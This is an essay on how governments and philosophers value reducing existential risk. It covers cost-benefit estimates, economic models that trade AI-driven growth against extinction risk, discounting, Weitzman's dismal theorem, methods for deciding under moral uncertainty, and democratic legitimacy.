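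The measure leaves out most of what longtermists care about. It counts future generations only as far as people alive today will pay to protect them. Governments usually apply it only to their own citizens, although the Biden administration included harm to foreigners when it estimated the cost of carbon emissions. The measure also gives no extra weight to a catastrophe that kills everyone. In a world of 8 billion people, cutting the risk of a war that would kill 5 billion by 1 in 1,000 lowers the average person's risk of death by 1 in 1,600. Cutting the risk of a plague that would kill everyone by 1 in 1,600 does the same, so the two cuts are worth the same, although only the second reduces the risk of extinction.

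### How far ordinary cost-benefit analysis goes

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that, even with these omissions, the measure can justify spending far more on preventing catastrophes. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They derive a risk of about 1.85% over the next decade from Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. This risk gives the average American roughly a 1% chance of dying in such an event, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

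Shulman and Thornley then propose a package that includes vaccine research, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of a world population of up to 9 billion, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays at the start and the whole benefit comes ten years later. Discounting at 7% a year then reduces the benefit to $646 billion.

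| | Cautious assumptions | Assumptions they find more reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the risk of catastrophe | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit to Americans | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit per dollar spent | $1.60 | $20 |

The weakest input is the assumed cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking us to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit our evidence about our own, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That seems plausible, but nobody has measured it. On the cautious assumptions, the package fails the test if it cuts the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points.

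The pandemic measures have firmer support. By one estimate, Covid cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth $32 billion a year, which is more than those measures cost. Pandemics that bad have occurred roughly once a century, so the calculation doesn't depend on forecasts of unprecedented events.

Longtermists would want to go further. Someone who thinks that the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss should accept huge sacrifices, including higher taxes and cuts to pensions and medical care, for tiny reductions in existential risk. Shulman and Thornley think that voters would reject such a policy, and that longtermists should ask governments only for policies that pass a cost-benefit test.

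They also expect the extra spending to achieve little, because each safety measure reduces the benefit of the others. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and monitoring wastewater would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but once one is in place, adding the other would remove only a quarter of a point.

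But if $10^{16}$ future lives are at stake, even a quarter of a percentage point is worth 25 trillion of them and would justify spending far more than a cost-benefit test allows. So a longtermist who accepts this limit is deferring to her fellow citizens, and Shulman and Thornley say she has moral reasons to respect their preferences.

Some projects, such as shelters from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, do little for people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would fund these to the extent that citizens will pay for them out of moral concern. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year. That willingness could grow. In one survey, the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction rose from 23% to 50% when researchers prompted them to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when researchers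 asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than today's.

(A government could also give future generations some weight without giving them overwhelming weight, so the choice isn't only between these two policies.)

### Trading growth against extinction

The price of a small risk doesn't tell a government how much risk of extinction to accept in return for much higher living standards. For that, it needs a social welfare function, which here adds up everyone's utility in every year that humanity survives. Economists usually assume that utility has constant relative risk aversion:

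$$u(c) = \bar{u} + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $c$ is a person's consumption as a multiple of today's average, and $\gamma$ is the curvature parameter, which sets how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as she consumes more. When $\gamma$ is 1, the fraction becomes the natural logarithm of $c$. If her consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to her when $\gamma$ is 1 and a quarter as much when $\gamma$ is 2. When $\gamma$ is above 1, her utility never exceeds $\bar{u}$, however rich she becomes.

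The constant $\bar{u}$ sets how good it is to be alive, compared with 0 for being dead. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the economist Jones derives it from the value of a statistical life. A value of $10 million for a person with 40 years left is $250,000 a year, or about six times what an average American consumes. With a curvature of 2, utility is then $7 - 1/c$. An average American, with $c = 1$, has a utility of 6, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7.

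Jones supposes that AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carry a single, immediate risk of killing everyone. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| Curvature | Growth of 10% | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10%, and death rates halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, raising utility from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of up to one in seven, or 14%. With Jones's discounting, the 2% growth that people would enjoy without AI halves this, which gives the figure of 7.1%.

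When the curvature is 2 or 3, longer lives change the result much more than wealth does. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy to 200 years, and the extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. In Jones's model, that change would justify a risk of 25% even with no extra growth. Bostrom's timing model for existing people also justifies high risks, for much the same reason.

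When Jones discounts the future less, the highest acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at a curvature of 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, discounting less raises the highest acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. Much of this increase comes from population growth, because the model keeps the birth rate fixed while fewer people die. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, Jones finds that doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of at most 50%. That is still a very large gamble, and the example assumes that medicine could never provide the extra years without AI.

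The acceptable risk also depends on who is choosing. In a version of the model where each year of AI use brings 10% growth and a 2% risk of extinction, AI is worth using only for people who value a year of life at less than five times their yearly consumption. With a curvature of 2, an average American values a year of life at six times their yearly consumption and should refuse, while someone who consumes half as much values it at 2.5 times theirs and should accept.

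Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use the same kind of function and get very different answers. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, they find that the highest acceptable risk is 45% at a curvature of 1, 0.28% at 1.5 and about 0.001% at 2. They conclude that a benevolent planner with realistic preferences would tolerate almost no risk of extinction.

Growiec and Prettner's acceptable risk of 0.001% is far below Jones's 4.9% mainly because they set utility to zero at a much lower level of consumption. They give a life at bare subsistence the same utility as death, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. With a curvature of 2, people today already have all but a 47,000th of the highest possible utility, so even enormous growth can hardly benefit them. Jones sets utility to zero at a seventh of average American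 consumption. If people today consumed 50 times the subsistence level, Growiec and Prettner's formulas would give an acceptable risk of about 9% at a curvature of 1.5 and 1% at 2. Their finding that almost no risk is acceptable therefore depends heavily on an assumption about when life stops being worth living.

Estimates of $\gamma$ may also measure the wrong thing. Economists infer it from how people save, work and take financial risks, but Growiec and Prettner warn that such behaviour may not reveal how much risk of extinction humanity should accept. People may accept a risk to themselves more readily than the same risk to everyone, because their children can outlive them. Jones's model treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, and he admits that many people would disagree.

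### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI is coming and asks how much to spend on protection. In his main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's national income would remove a quarter of the risk. He finds that the United States should spend 15.8% of its income on safety every year for ten years, even if it gives no weight to future generations. If it counts one future generation as large as the present one, the figure is 29.5%.

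For comparison, he estimates that Americans gave up about 4% of national income to limit Covid, which had a death rate of about 0.3%.

Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk, how much of it spending could remove and the value of life. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of national income, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. By his rough formula, the first dollar spent in the main example yields about three dollars of benefit. If spending were only a fifth as effective, it would yield 60 cents, and it would be best to spend nothing.

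The average of 8.1% is also not a recommendation for a government that doesn't know which simulation is correct, because the best single budget across all the simulations may differ from the average of the best budgets for each. Gilson (2026) reported Jones's more cautious conclusion that the country should spend at least 1% of its income, or more than $310 billion a year.

In newer models, growth does not always come at the expense of safety. Jones's first model assumes that refusing AI carries no risk of extinction, but if dangerous technologies already exist, halting development is also risky. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out that development can bring protective technology sooner and make people richer, and therefore more willing to pay for safety. They find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

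In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a regulator limits both the monthly risk of catastrophe and how long AI development may be delayed, instead of converting risk and benefit into a single number. Gan works out whether a company can meet both limits. In his example, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Doing safety research first reduces that risk to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value they would get from AI services over five years. Most people would accept that trade without knowing the exact value of survival. But a limit of 1% a month still allows an 11% risk over a year, so whoever sets the limit has to judge how much danger the benefits justify.

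Social welfare functions also take a position on what a good future contains. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects that consumption, total utility and survival leave much of a good life unspecified. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) includes a number, $\lambda$, for whether the consumption of AI systems counts. Economic data can't determine its value. If $\lambda$ is 0, AI systems are tools, and whatever they consume for themselves is waste. If it is 1, they are humanity's descendants, and their wellbeing could make up for the collapse of human consumption.

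### Does welfare count for less because it comes later?

Governments discount future money partly because they could invest it instead. At 7% a year, a dollar nearly doubles in ten years, so a programme that takes ten years to save lives has to be weighed against what the invested money could do. Future people may also be richer, and if they are, an extra dollar will do less for them. With a curvature of 2 and growth of 2% a year, the value of an extra dollar falls by about 4% a year.

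Neither reason implies that a future person's life matters less. That requires a pure time preference, which gives welfare less weight merely because it comes later. At a rate of 2% a year, welfare a thousand years away gets a weight of

$$e^{-0.02 \times 1000} \approx 2 \times 10^{-9}$$

or about two in a billion. If Bostrom's $10^{16}$ lives all took place then, they would count for about as much as 20 million lives today.

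The rate can determine whether a planner accepts certain extinction. Growiec and Prettner consider an AI that makes the economy grow by 30% a year until it kills everyone on a known date. The alternative is growth of 1.75% a year forever, with no risk of extinction. The table shows how far away the date must be for the planner to choose the AI.

| Discount rate | Curvature of 1 | Curvature of 1.5 |
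|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 267 years | 3,567 years |
| 1% | 85 years | 613 years |
| 3% | 42 years | 196 years |
| 5% | 30 years | 118 years |

With a discount rate of 3% and a curvature of 1, the planner would choose 43 years of very rapid growth followed by everyone's death. Most people would find that choice monstrous, and many of those alive today would be among the dead.

The main argument against a pure time preference is that someone's date of birth, like her place of birth, has no bearing on how much her suffering matters. The economist Frank Ramsey, whose 1928 model of saving is the basis for much of this work, called the practice "ethically indefensible". At a rate of 2% a year, one death today is worse than 400 million deaths in a thousand years. A ruler in 1026 who used that rate would have given the 8 billion people alive now as much weight in total as about 16 of his subjects.

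One argument for discounting is that people care more about the near future, and a democratic government should respect that. American agencies have cited people's own time preference as a reason to discount. But someone who would rather have a holiday this year than next is choosing only for herself, and that preference doesn't entitle her to discount other people's lives.

A better argument appeals to special relationships. Parents may care more about their own children than about strangers, and perhaps each generation may favour its immediate successors. This could justify giving less weight to distant people, but not a weight that keeps shrinking by 2% a year. We have no closer relationship with people who will live in 3026 than with those who will live in 4026, yet the formula gives the first group nearly 500 million times as much weight.

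Others argue that without discounting, the present generation would have to sacrifice almost everything. On Jones's function with a curvature of 2, halving everyone's consumption for 30 years lowers each person's total utility by 30 units. If a population of the same size then lived for a billion years, a gain of 0.00000003 units per person per year would make up for that loss. This is a serious problem for anyone who says we must always do what has the highest expected value. But it may show that there are limits to what a generation is morally required to give up, rather than that later welfare is worth less.

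There is also a mathematical reason to discount future welfare. If humanity could last forever, undiscounted welfare can add up to infinity under every policy, and Growiec and Prettner mark some of their comparisons "not defined" because of this. A less arbitrary solution is to discount for the possibility that humanity won't survive. A constant 0.1% yearly risk of extinction gives welfare a thousand years away a weight of 37%, because that is the chance that anyone will be there to enjoy it. This is ordinary weighting by probability. It should include only dangers that the policy leaves unchanged, because otherwise the government would be assuming the extinction it was trying to prevent.

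Lowering the discount rate can make a planner accept more risk. When Growiec and Prettner lower it from 3% to 0.2% with a utility curvature of 1, the acceptable risk of immediate extinction rises from 45% to 88%. At that curvature utility has no upper limit, so a patient planner gives more weight to the vast wealth of the distant future. If utility is bounded, patience can make the planner more cautious.

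### Can willingness to pay be unlimited?

With curvature above 1, utility has an upper limit but no lower limit. As consumption approaches zero, $7 - 1/c$ falls towards minus infinity. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that this can make ordinary cost-benefit analysis break down, a result known as the dismal theorem.

Suppose that future consumption has a 1-in-2 chance of being half of today's, a 1-in-4 chance of being a quarter, a 1-in-8 chance of being an eighth, and so on. With a curvature of 2, a small extra amount of consumption is worth 4 times as much as today in the first case, 16 times as much in the second and 64 times as much in the third. Multiplying by the probabilities gives

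$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 16 + \tfrac{1}{8} \times 64 + \dots = 2 + 4 + 8 + \dots = \infty$$

So there is no limit to how much consumption we should give up today for each unit of the first small amount that is certain to reach the future.

Weitzman's theorem applies beyond these convenient numbers, at any curvature that stays above zero, as long as the probabilities of disaster have a "fat tail", meaning they fall more slowly than exponentially as disasters get worse. He argues that fat tails are normal for unprecedented events, because we have to estimate the chance of extremes from a limited record that contains none. For climate change, he used 22 studies that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change cited in 2007 to make a rough estimate of a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming in about two centuries and a 1% chance of more than 20°C.

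In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), the climate economist William Nordhaus agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters, but found that the theorem needs special conditions that don't hold in many uncertain situations. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular model.

The infinite value also applies only to the first tiny amount of consumption we guarantee to future people, which makes it less alarming. If we could guarantee them even 1% of today's consumption, nobody would fall below that level, and each further unit of their consumption would be worth at most 10,000 units of ours. Real policies can't offer such a guarantee anyway. Cutting emissions makes collapse less likely but doesn't feed people after a collapse, and some policies might cause other disasters.

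Utility also cannot plausibly fall without limit. On Jones's utility function, life is worse than death below a seventh of today's American consumption, so a world close to zero consumption would be almost infinitely worse than extinction. But people would die well before consumption fell that low. Weitzman himself makes the answer finite by adding a limit. He compares this limit to the value of a statistical life, but it represents what we would give up to avoid the end of civilisation or of the natural world.

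The result depends heavily on that limit. In the example above, if consumption can't fall below about a thousandth of today's level, a small guaranteed amount in the future is worth about 3,000 times as much as the same amount today. If the limit is a millionth, the figure is about 3 million. Nobody can find the right limit from data on smoke alarms or miners' wages. Counting extinction as 8 billion deaths at $10 million each makes a one-in-a-million risk of it cost $80 billion. Adding Bostrom's $10^{16}$ future lives at the same price raises the cost to about $100 quadrillion.

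## How can one choose when several definitions of value are credible?

The value of slightly reducing the risk of extinction depends greatly on whether future lives count. Few people are sure either that those lives should count in full or that they shouldn't count at all. Anyone who is unsure has to choose between policies before knowing which definition of value is right.

### Averaging over moral theories

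One proposal treats uncertainty about morality like uncertainty about facts. She gives each moral theory a credence, which is her degree of confidence in it, and averages the theories' verdicts. If $c_i$ is her credence in theory $i$ and $v_i(A)$ is the value that theory gives to option $A$, she should pick the option with the highest

$$EMV(A) = c_1 v_1(A) + c_2 v_2(A) + \dots + c_n v_n(A)$$

One can choose between options by weighing how much is at stake under each theory as well as how likely that theory is. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, call this approach expected moral value. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, discuss a similar rule called maximising expected choiceworthiness. Greaves and Ord compare the approach with locking a bicycle. The chance of theft on any given day is small, but turning a key is much less trouble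 than losing the bicycle.

The rule needs a common scale, because each theory's values come in its own units. Greaves and Ord imagine one population of 4 people with a welfare of 50 each and another of 16 people with a welfare of 25 each. The second population scores 25 points lower on the average view and 200 points higher on the total view. With equal credence in the two views, the second population wins if we compare these numbers directly, but the first wins if we multiply all of the average view's values by a million, and nothing stops us from doing so. Some philosophers, including Broome, conclude that most theories of value can't be compared in this way.

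### Putting theories on one scale

A normalisation is a rule for choosing the units. The main ones hold different things equal across theories:

- *Range* normalisation equalises the distance between the worst option and the best.
- *Best-to-zero* normalisation equalises the distance between a neutral point, such as extinction, and the best outcome. It gives the same result as range normalisation when nothing is worse than the neutral point.
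- *Variance* normalisation equalises how widely a theory's values spread around their mean.
- Normalisation by a *standard difference* picks something the theories seem to agree about, such as the value of saving a life today, and gives it the same value on each.

Take the government that could launch superintelligence now or wait ten years. On the total view, waiting scored 0.85 and launching 0.80. For existing people, dividing the expected years of life by 1,400 gives 0.67 for waiting and 0.80 for launching. If extinction is 0 and the best future is 1 on both views, and the government has equal credence in each, then launching is worth 0.80 and waiting is worth

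$$0.5 \times 0.85 + 0.5 \times 0.67 = 0.76$$

so launching wins. Now suppose instead that saving the life of someone with 40 years left is worth 40 on both views. Waiting costs existing people about $1.5 \times 10^{12}$ years of life in total, but on the total view it also adds $5 \times 10^{16}$ expected years for later generations. Waiting wins by a huge margin, although neither view has changed its verdict.

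Variance normalisation requires a guess about all the options the government might ever face. Suppose the person-affecting view's scores for these options are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the total view scores about 1% of the options near 1 and nearly all the rest near 0. The standard deviations are then 0.29 and 0.10. Dividing each view's scores by their standard deviation makes the two views' stakes almost equal.

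| What the views have in common | Total view's stake in waiting | Person-affecting view's stake in launching | Credence in the total view above which waiting wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction at 0, best future at 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 72% |
| Range across these two options | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Variance across many options | 0.50 | 0.46 | 48% |
| Value of a life saved today | $5 \times 10^{16}$ years | $1.5 \times 10^{12}$ years | 0.003% |

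So the choice of scale can decide the matter, and it needs a justification of its own.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, defend variance normalisation because it seems to give every theory equal influence. They reject rules that consider only the options available to the decision-maker, such as the one in the second row of the table. Under such rules, one decision can't matter more than another according to the same theory, and someone can end up choosing A over B, B over C and then C over A.

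One argument against range normalisation concerns Sophie, who can save her family by lying to a murderer. She has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She has 1% credence in a theory that forbids lying and classes nearly all actions as either permissible or absolutely wrong. Saving her family makes a difference of only a tiny fraction of the first theory's range, while lying makes a difference of the second theory's whole range. Under range normalisation, she should therefore not lie, even if her credence in the absolute ban were one in a hundred million. Variance normalisation reduces this problem because it also accounts for all the options between the extremes.

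But it's not clear that a theory, unlike a person, can be treated unfairly. If a theory implies that little is at stake, representing it accurately may mean giving it little influence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. Variance is also hard to use, since nobody knows how a theory's values are distributed over all possible options. In the launch example, if the total view put half of the options near 1 and half near 0, the credence needed for waiting to win would rise from 48% to 82%.

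A standard difference is better justified when two theories share some content. The total view and the person-affecting view can agree about what a year of life is worth to someone alive today and disagree only about who else counts. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, similarly looks for groups of theories whose shared principles are strong enough to support comparisons. By contrast, setting extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 on both views assumes that they agree about how much humanity stands to lose, which is what they disagree about. So the last row of the table seems the most natural for these two views.

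The method works less well for the average and total views, because neither theory determines which world to use for the comparison. If the two views are set to agree about the value of changes in a world with one inhabitant, the total view will dominate nearly every real decision about population. If they are set to agree about changes in a world of $10^{100}$ people, the average view will dominate instead.

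### Why large populations tend to win

Greaves and Ord show that the total view dominates in more than one example. Suppose humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion people in each century. The present generation could reduce the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 if everyone gave up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare. The sacrifice is equivalent to 7 million lives, and the reduction in risk saves 700 million lives in expectation. On the total view, the sacrifice therefore produces a net gain of 693 million lives, while on a person-affecting view it produces a loss of 7 million. The gain is 99 times the loss, so anyone with more than about 1% credence in the total view should make the sacrifice.

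Their figures for space settlement are more extreme. If present people could start settlements on 100,000 planets by accepting a 10% lower quality of life for a century, the stakes would be 100 million times higher on the total view than on the other view. Both calculations put the two views on a common scale by assuming that they agree about the welfare of people alive today. With range or variance normalisation, Greaves and Ord find that whether the total view dominates depends on the details.

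They also prove a more general result, illustrated by adding one person with a welfare of 5 to a group whose average is 10. On the total view, this adds 5 units of value however large the group is. On the average view, it removes 0.5 if the group has nine members, but only about 0.0000000006 if it has eight billion. Whatever fixed exchange rate we choose between the two theories, the total view is decisive if the group is large enough. The same happens with extinction and space settlement, because the value at stake on the total view grows in proportion to the future population, while on most rival views it levels off.

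Averaging over theories favours views whose stakes grow with population, but these views don't always favour survival. Strictly speaking, the view that prevails is a critical-level view, which subtracts a fixed amount from each person's welfare. Someone with 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a critical level of 10 should act as if she had 50% credence in a critical level of 2. If she expects future people's welfare to average less than 2, a larger future population will count against survival. *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term* (Rozendal 2019) points out that the stakes also grow without limit on asymmetric views. Suppose one future person in ten has a welfare of −10 and the rest have 10. The total view values an average future life at 8, while a strict asymmetric view, which counts only the miserable lives, values it at −1. The asymmetric view would then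 prevail if she gave it more than eight times as much credence as the total view.

Many people will see this as a reason to reject the averaging rule. If tiny credences can decide everything, an absurd theory can determine what the rule recommends. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine a theory on which nobody may lie unless the lie does at least as much good as saving $10^{100}$ lives. If that theory also values saving lives as utilitarians do, the averaging rule would forbid someone with a one-in-a-million credence in it from lying to save billions of people. Greaves and Ord agree that a tiny credence that setting cats on fire is good shouldn't guide anyone's behaviour.

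They reply that the total view is a serious theory with many informed supporters, so an honest enquirer shouldn't give it a credence much below 1%. Acting on it is therefore more like buying insurance than like handing one's wallet to a stranger who promises astronomical rewards. This is persuasive about the sacrifice of 0.1%, where the threshold is a credence of 1%, but less so about the launch decision, where even someone 99.99% sure that the total view is false would have to follow it.

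Greaves and Ord find another consequence of the rule harder to defend. However wonderful a population is, the rule ranks some vastly larger population above it, even if the larger population's members live only slightly above the critical level and the person choosing has very little credence in any view that uses such a level. They think this may justify changing the rule for tiny credences and enormous stakes. They also accept that someone could reasonably reject the rule altogether, though that person would then need another way to choose.

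### Acting on the most credible theory

The simplest alternative is to follow the theory in which one has most credence. This needs no common scale. But if someone's leading theory has only 10% of her credence, she may choose an option that she is 90% sure is much worse. The result also depends on how she counts theories. If she treats the total view as one theory, it may have the most credence, but if she splits it into versions with different accounts of welfare, each version may have less credence than a rival theory.

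Gustafsson once defended this approach but rejects it in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*. He argues that it can lead to a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory one finds credible. Suppose a government slightly favours one theory this year and another next year. Each year, it takes an option that gains 1 point on the theory it currently favours and loses 10 on the other. After two years, it is 9 points worse off on both theories. Gustafsson finds that the problem also affects variance normalisation and other methods that avoid direct comparisons between theories.

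### A parliament of theories

Bostrom (2009) introduced the idea of a moral parliament, in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. The delegates debate, bargain and vote, and one does what the parliament decides. He thought this metaphor was roughly right but not fully specified.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop a version that uses proportional chances voting, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. This gives the delegates a reason to compromise. In the launch example, two equal groups that refused to bargain would leave the decision to a coin toss, worth 0.825 on the total view and about 0.73 on the person-affecting view. Suppose a five-year pause would reduce the risk of extinction to 16%. By the earlier calculations, the pause scores 0.84 on the total view and 0.74 on the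 person-affecting view, so both groups should vote for it. The averaging rule with extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 would still favour launching immediately, because the pause averages 0.79, which is lower than the average for launching.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, use bargaining theory to study a parliament of moral theories. One standard solution picks the option with the largest product of the two theories' gains over what they would get without a deal. Multiplying one theory's values by a million would multiply every product by a million, so the same option would win. A parliament that uses this solution therefore needs no common scale for the theories' values.

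The drawback of a moral parliament is that it can't take into account that a decision matters far more on one theory than on another, unless the delegates have something else to trade. If the only options are to launch or wait and the delegates are evenly split, a coin toss settles the choice, regardless of whether the future holds a billion lives or $10^{16}$. A parliament may even prefer the coin toss to both options, which violates the independence axiom. In the forum thread *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, Wei Dai described the treatment of astronomical stakes as a central open problem for the model. For instance, delegates for the total view might agree to have less influence if the reachable universe turns out to be small in return for more if it turns out to be large. It isn't clear whether we should act as if they had already made that deal.

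### Options that do well on many views

Sometimes one option is better on every credible definition of value, so the choice doesn't depend on how the definitions are scaled against each other. For example, with more realistic death rates, a ten-year wait that cut the launch risk to 13% was slightly better than launching immediately, even for existing people. On the total view, waiting scores 0.87 and launching immediately scores 0.80. The earlier rule for sets of value functions works in the same way within a single theory. Because both views favour waiting in this case, research that speeds up safety progress could resolve the dispute over when to launch, even if people still disagree about which view is right.

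Agreement between definitions of value is easiest to find on cheap measures against large risks, and much harder to find when a policy requires serious sacrifices from people alive today. One could then look for an option that does fairly well under most definitions, but judging this requires a way to compare a small loss under one definition with a large loss under another.

### Whose definition should guide public policy?

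An official who chooses credences privately still has to explain why other people should accept the results. Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the field's standard definitions assume one contested outlook, which they call the techno-utopian approach. It combines total utilitarianism, strong longtermism and transhumanism, which holds that exploring enhanced or post-human forms of life has great value.

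Cremer and Kemp's clearest evidence is a case like Arepo's happy civilisation that never leaves Earth. Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe, so a billion years of sustainable, equal life without major technological progress falls into the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp add that the definition treats the two outcomes as morally equivalent, which goes too far, because two events can belong to one category without being equally bad. But someone who follows maxipok does treat them alike, and many people would find that bizarre.

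Cremer and Kemp argue that more abstract definitions, which mention only "potential" or "expected value", often hide the choice of values rather than avoid it, because writers who use them go on to describe potential in terms of space settlement and advanced technology. They credit Bostrom's definition with at least making its values easy to see and reject. They also object to Ord's plan to make humanity safe first and decide later, in a "Long Reflection", what its potential is, because nobody can remove the threat of dystopia without first deciding which futures are dystopian. They accept that extinction is a partial exception, since most people agree that we should avoid it.

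Cremer and Kemp cite two surveys to show that the outlook is unusual. In one, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism. In the other, a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of respondents were men. These surveys don't measure what most people want from the distant future, and Cremer and Kemp themselves call for better ones. They also grant that an unpopular view may be true, but they object to letting a small group impose its view on everyone when nobody knows which view is right.

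One reader of Cremer's forum post about the paper, also titled *Democratising Risk*, complained that it often lacked arguments for its claims and ignored the difficulty of representing future generations. Other readers replied that the field's priorities don't depend on the full outlook. Suppose someone wants eight billion unmodified humans to live on Earth for another 100,000 years, and counts each of their years at 1% of ours. The total is still $8 \times 10^{12}$ years, about 25 times the years that people alive today have left. This is a good argument for preventing extinction, but it doesn't help us evaluate the society that lives contentedly without new technology.

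Another reply is that research fields needn't represent everyone. People who care unusually strongly about the distant future study it, as people who care that much about animals study animal welfare, and each group may do more good by its own standards that way. This division of labour stops working when research leads to policies that affect everyone, such as worldwide surveillance to prevent a catastrophe. But a vote among people alive today leaves out nearly everyone who would ever live, so someone who holds the total view can call that undemocratic too.

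Cremer and Kemp also argue that democratic deliberation tends to produce better decisions, citing work in which diverse groups solve problems more accurately than uniform ones. That supports wider participation in estimating risks, but in choosing values only if there are right answers about value for a group to find, or if people have a right to a say regardless.

They recommend studying how likely extinction is separately from how bad it would be, and putting choices between futures to citizens' assemblies. Public reason liberals in political philosophy go further, holding that a state may act only in ways it can justify to all reasonable people. Barrett and Schmidt's *Moral uncertainty and public justification* combines that principle with the literature on moral uncertainty.

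A smaller step would be to publish the value function behind each recommendation, along with the changes that would reverse it. If a government recommended waiting because of the total view, it could publish something like this:

| Assumption | Figure used | Waiting stops being better if the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction from a launch in ten years | 15% | Above 20% |
| Chance that waiting leads to another catastrophe or a permanent ban | 0% | Above about 6% |
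| Yearly discount on future welfare | 0% | Above about 0.6% |
| Value of a future person's year of life, compared with a year of ours | 1 | Below about 1/30,000 |

Each limit assumes that the other figures stay the same. Forecasters can dispute the first two rows without discussing ethics. The last two rows are moral judgements, and a citizen who rejects them can see why she might prefer to launch even if she accepts every probability. A government that averaged over several theories would also have to publish its credences and its choice of scale, since changing the scale alone moved the credence needed to justify waiting from 72% to 0.003%.

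Transport departments already disclose the price they put on a statistical life, so there is a precedent for publishing the break-even figures. Publishing them doesn't determine whose values should prevail, and Cremer and Kemp warn that numbers can make personal preferences look objective. But it would reduce that danger, because readers could see how much of the recommendation came from evidence and how much from a moral choice.
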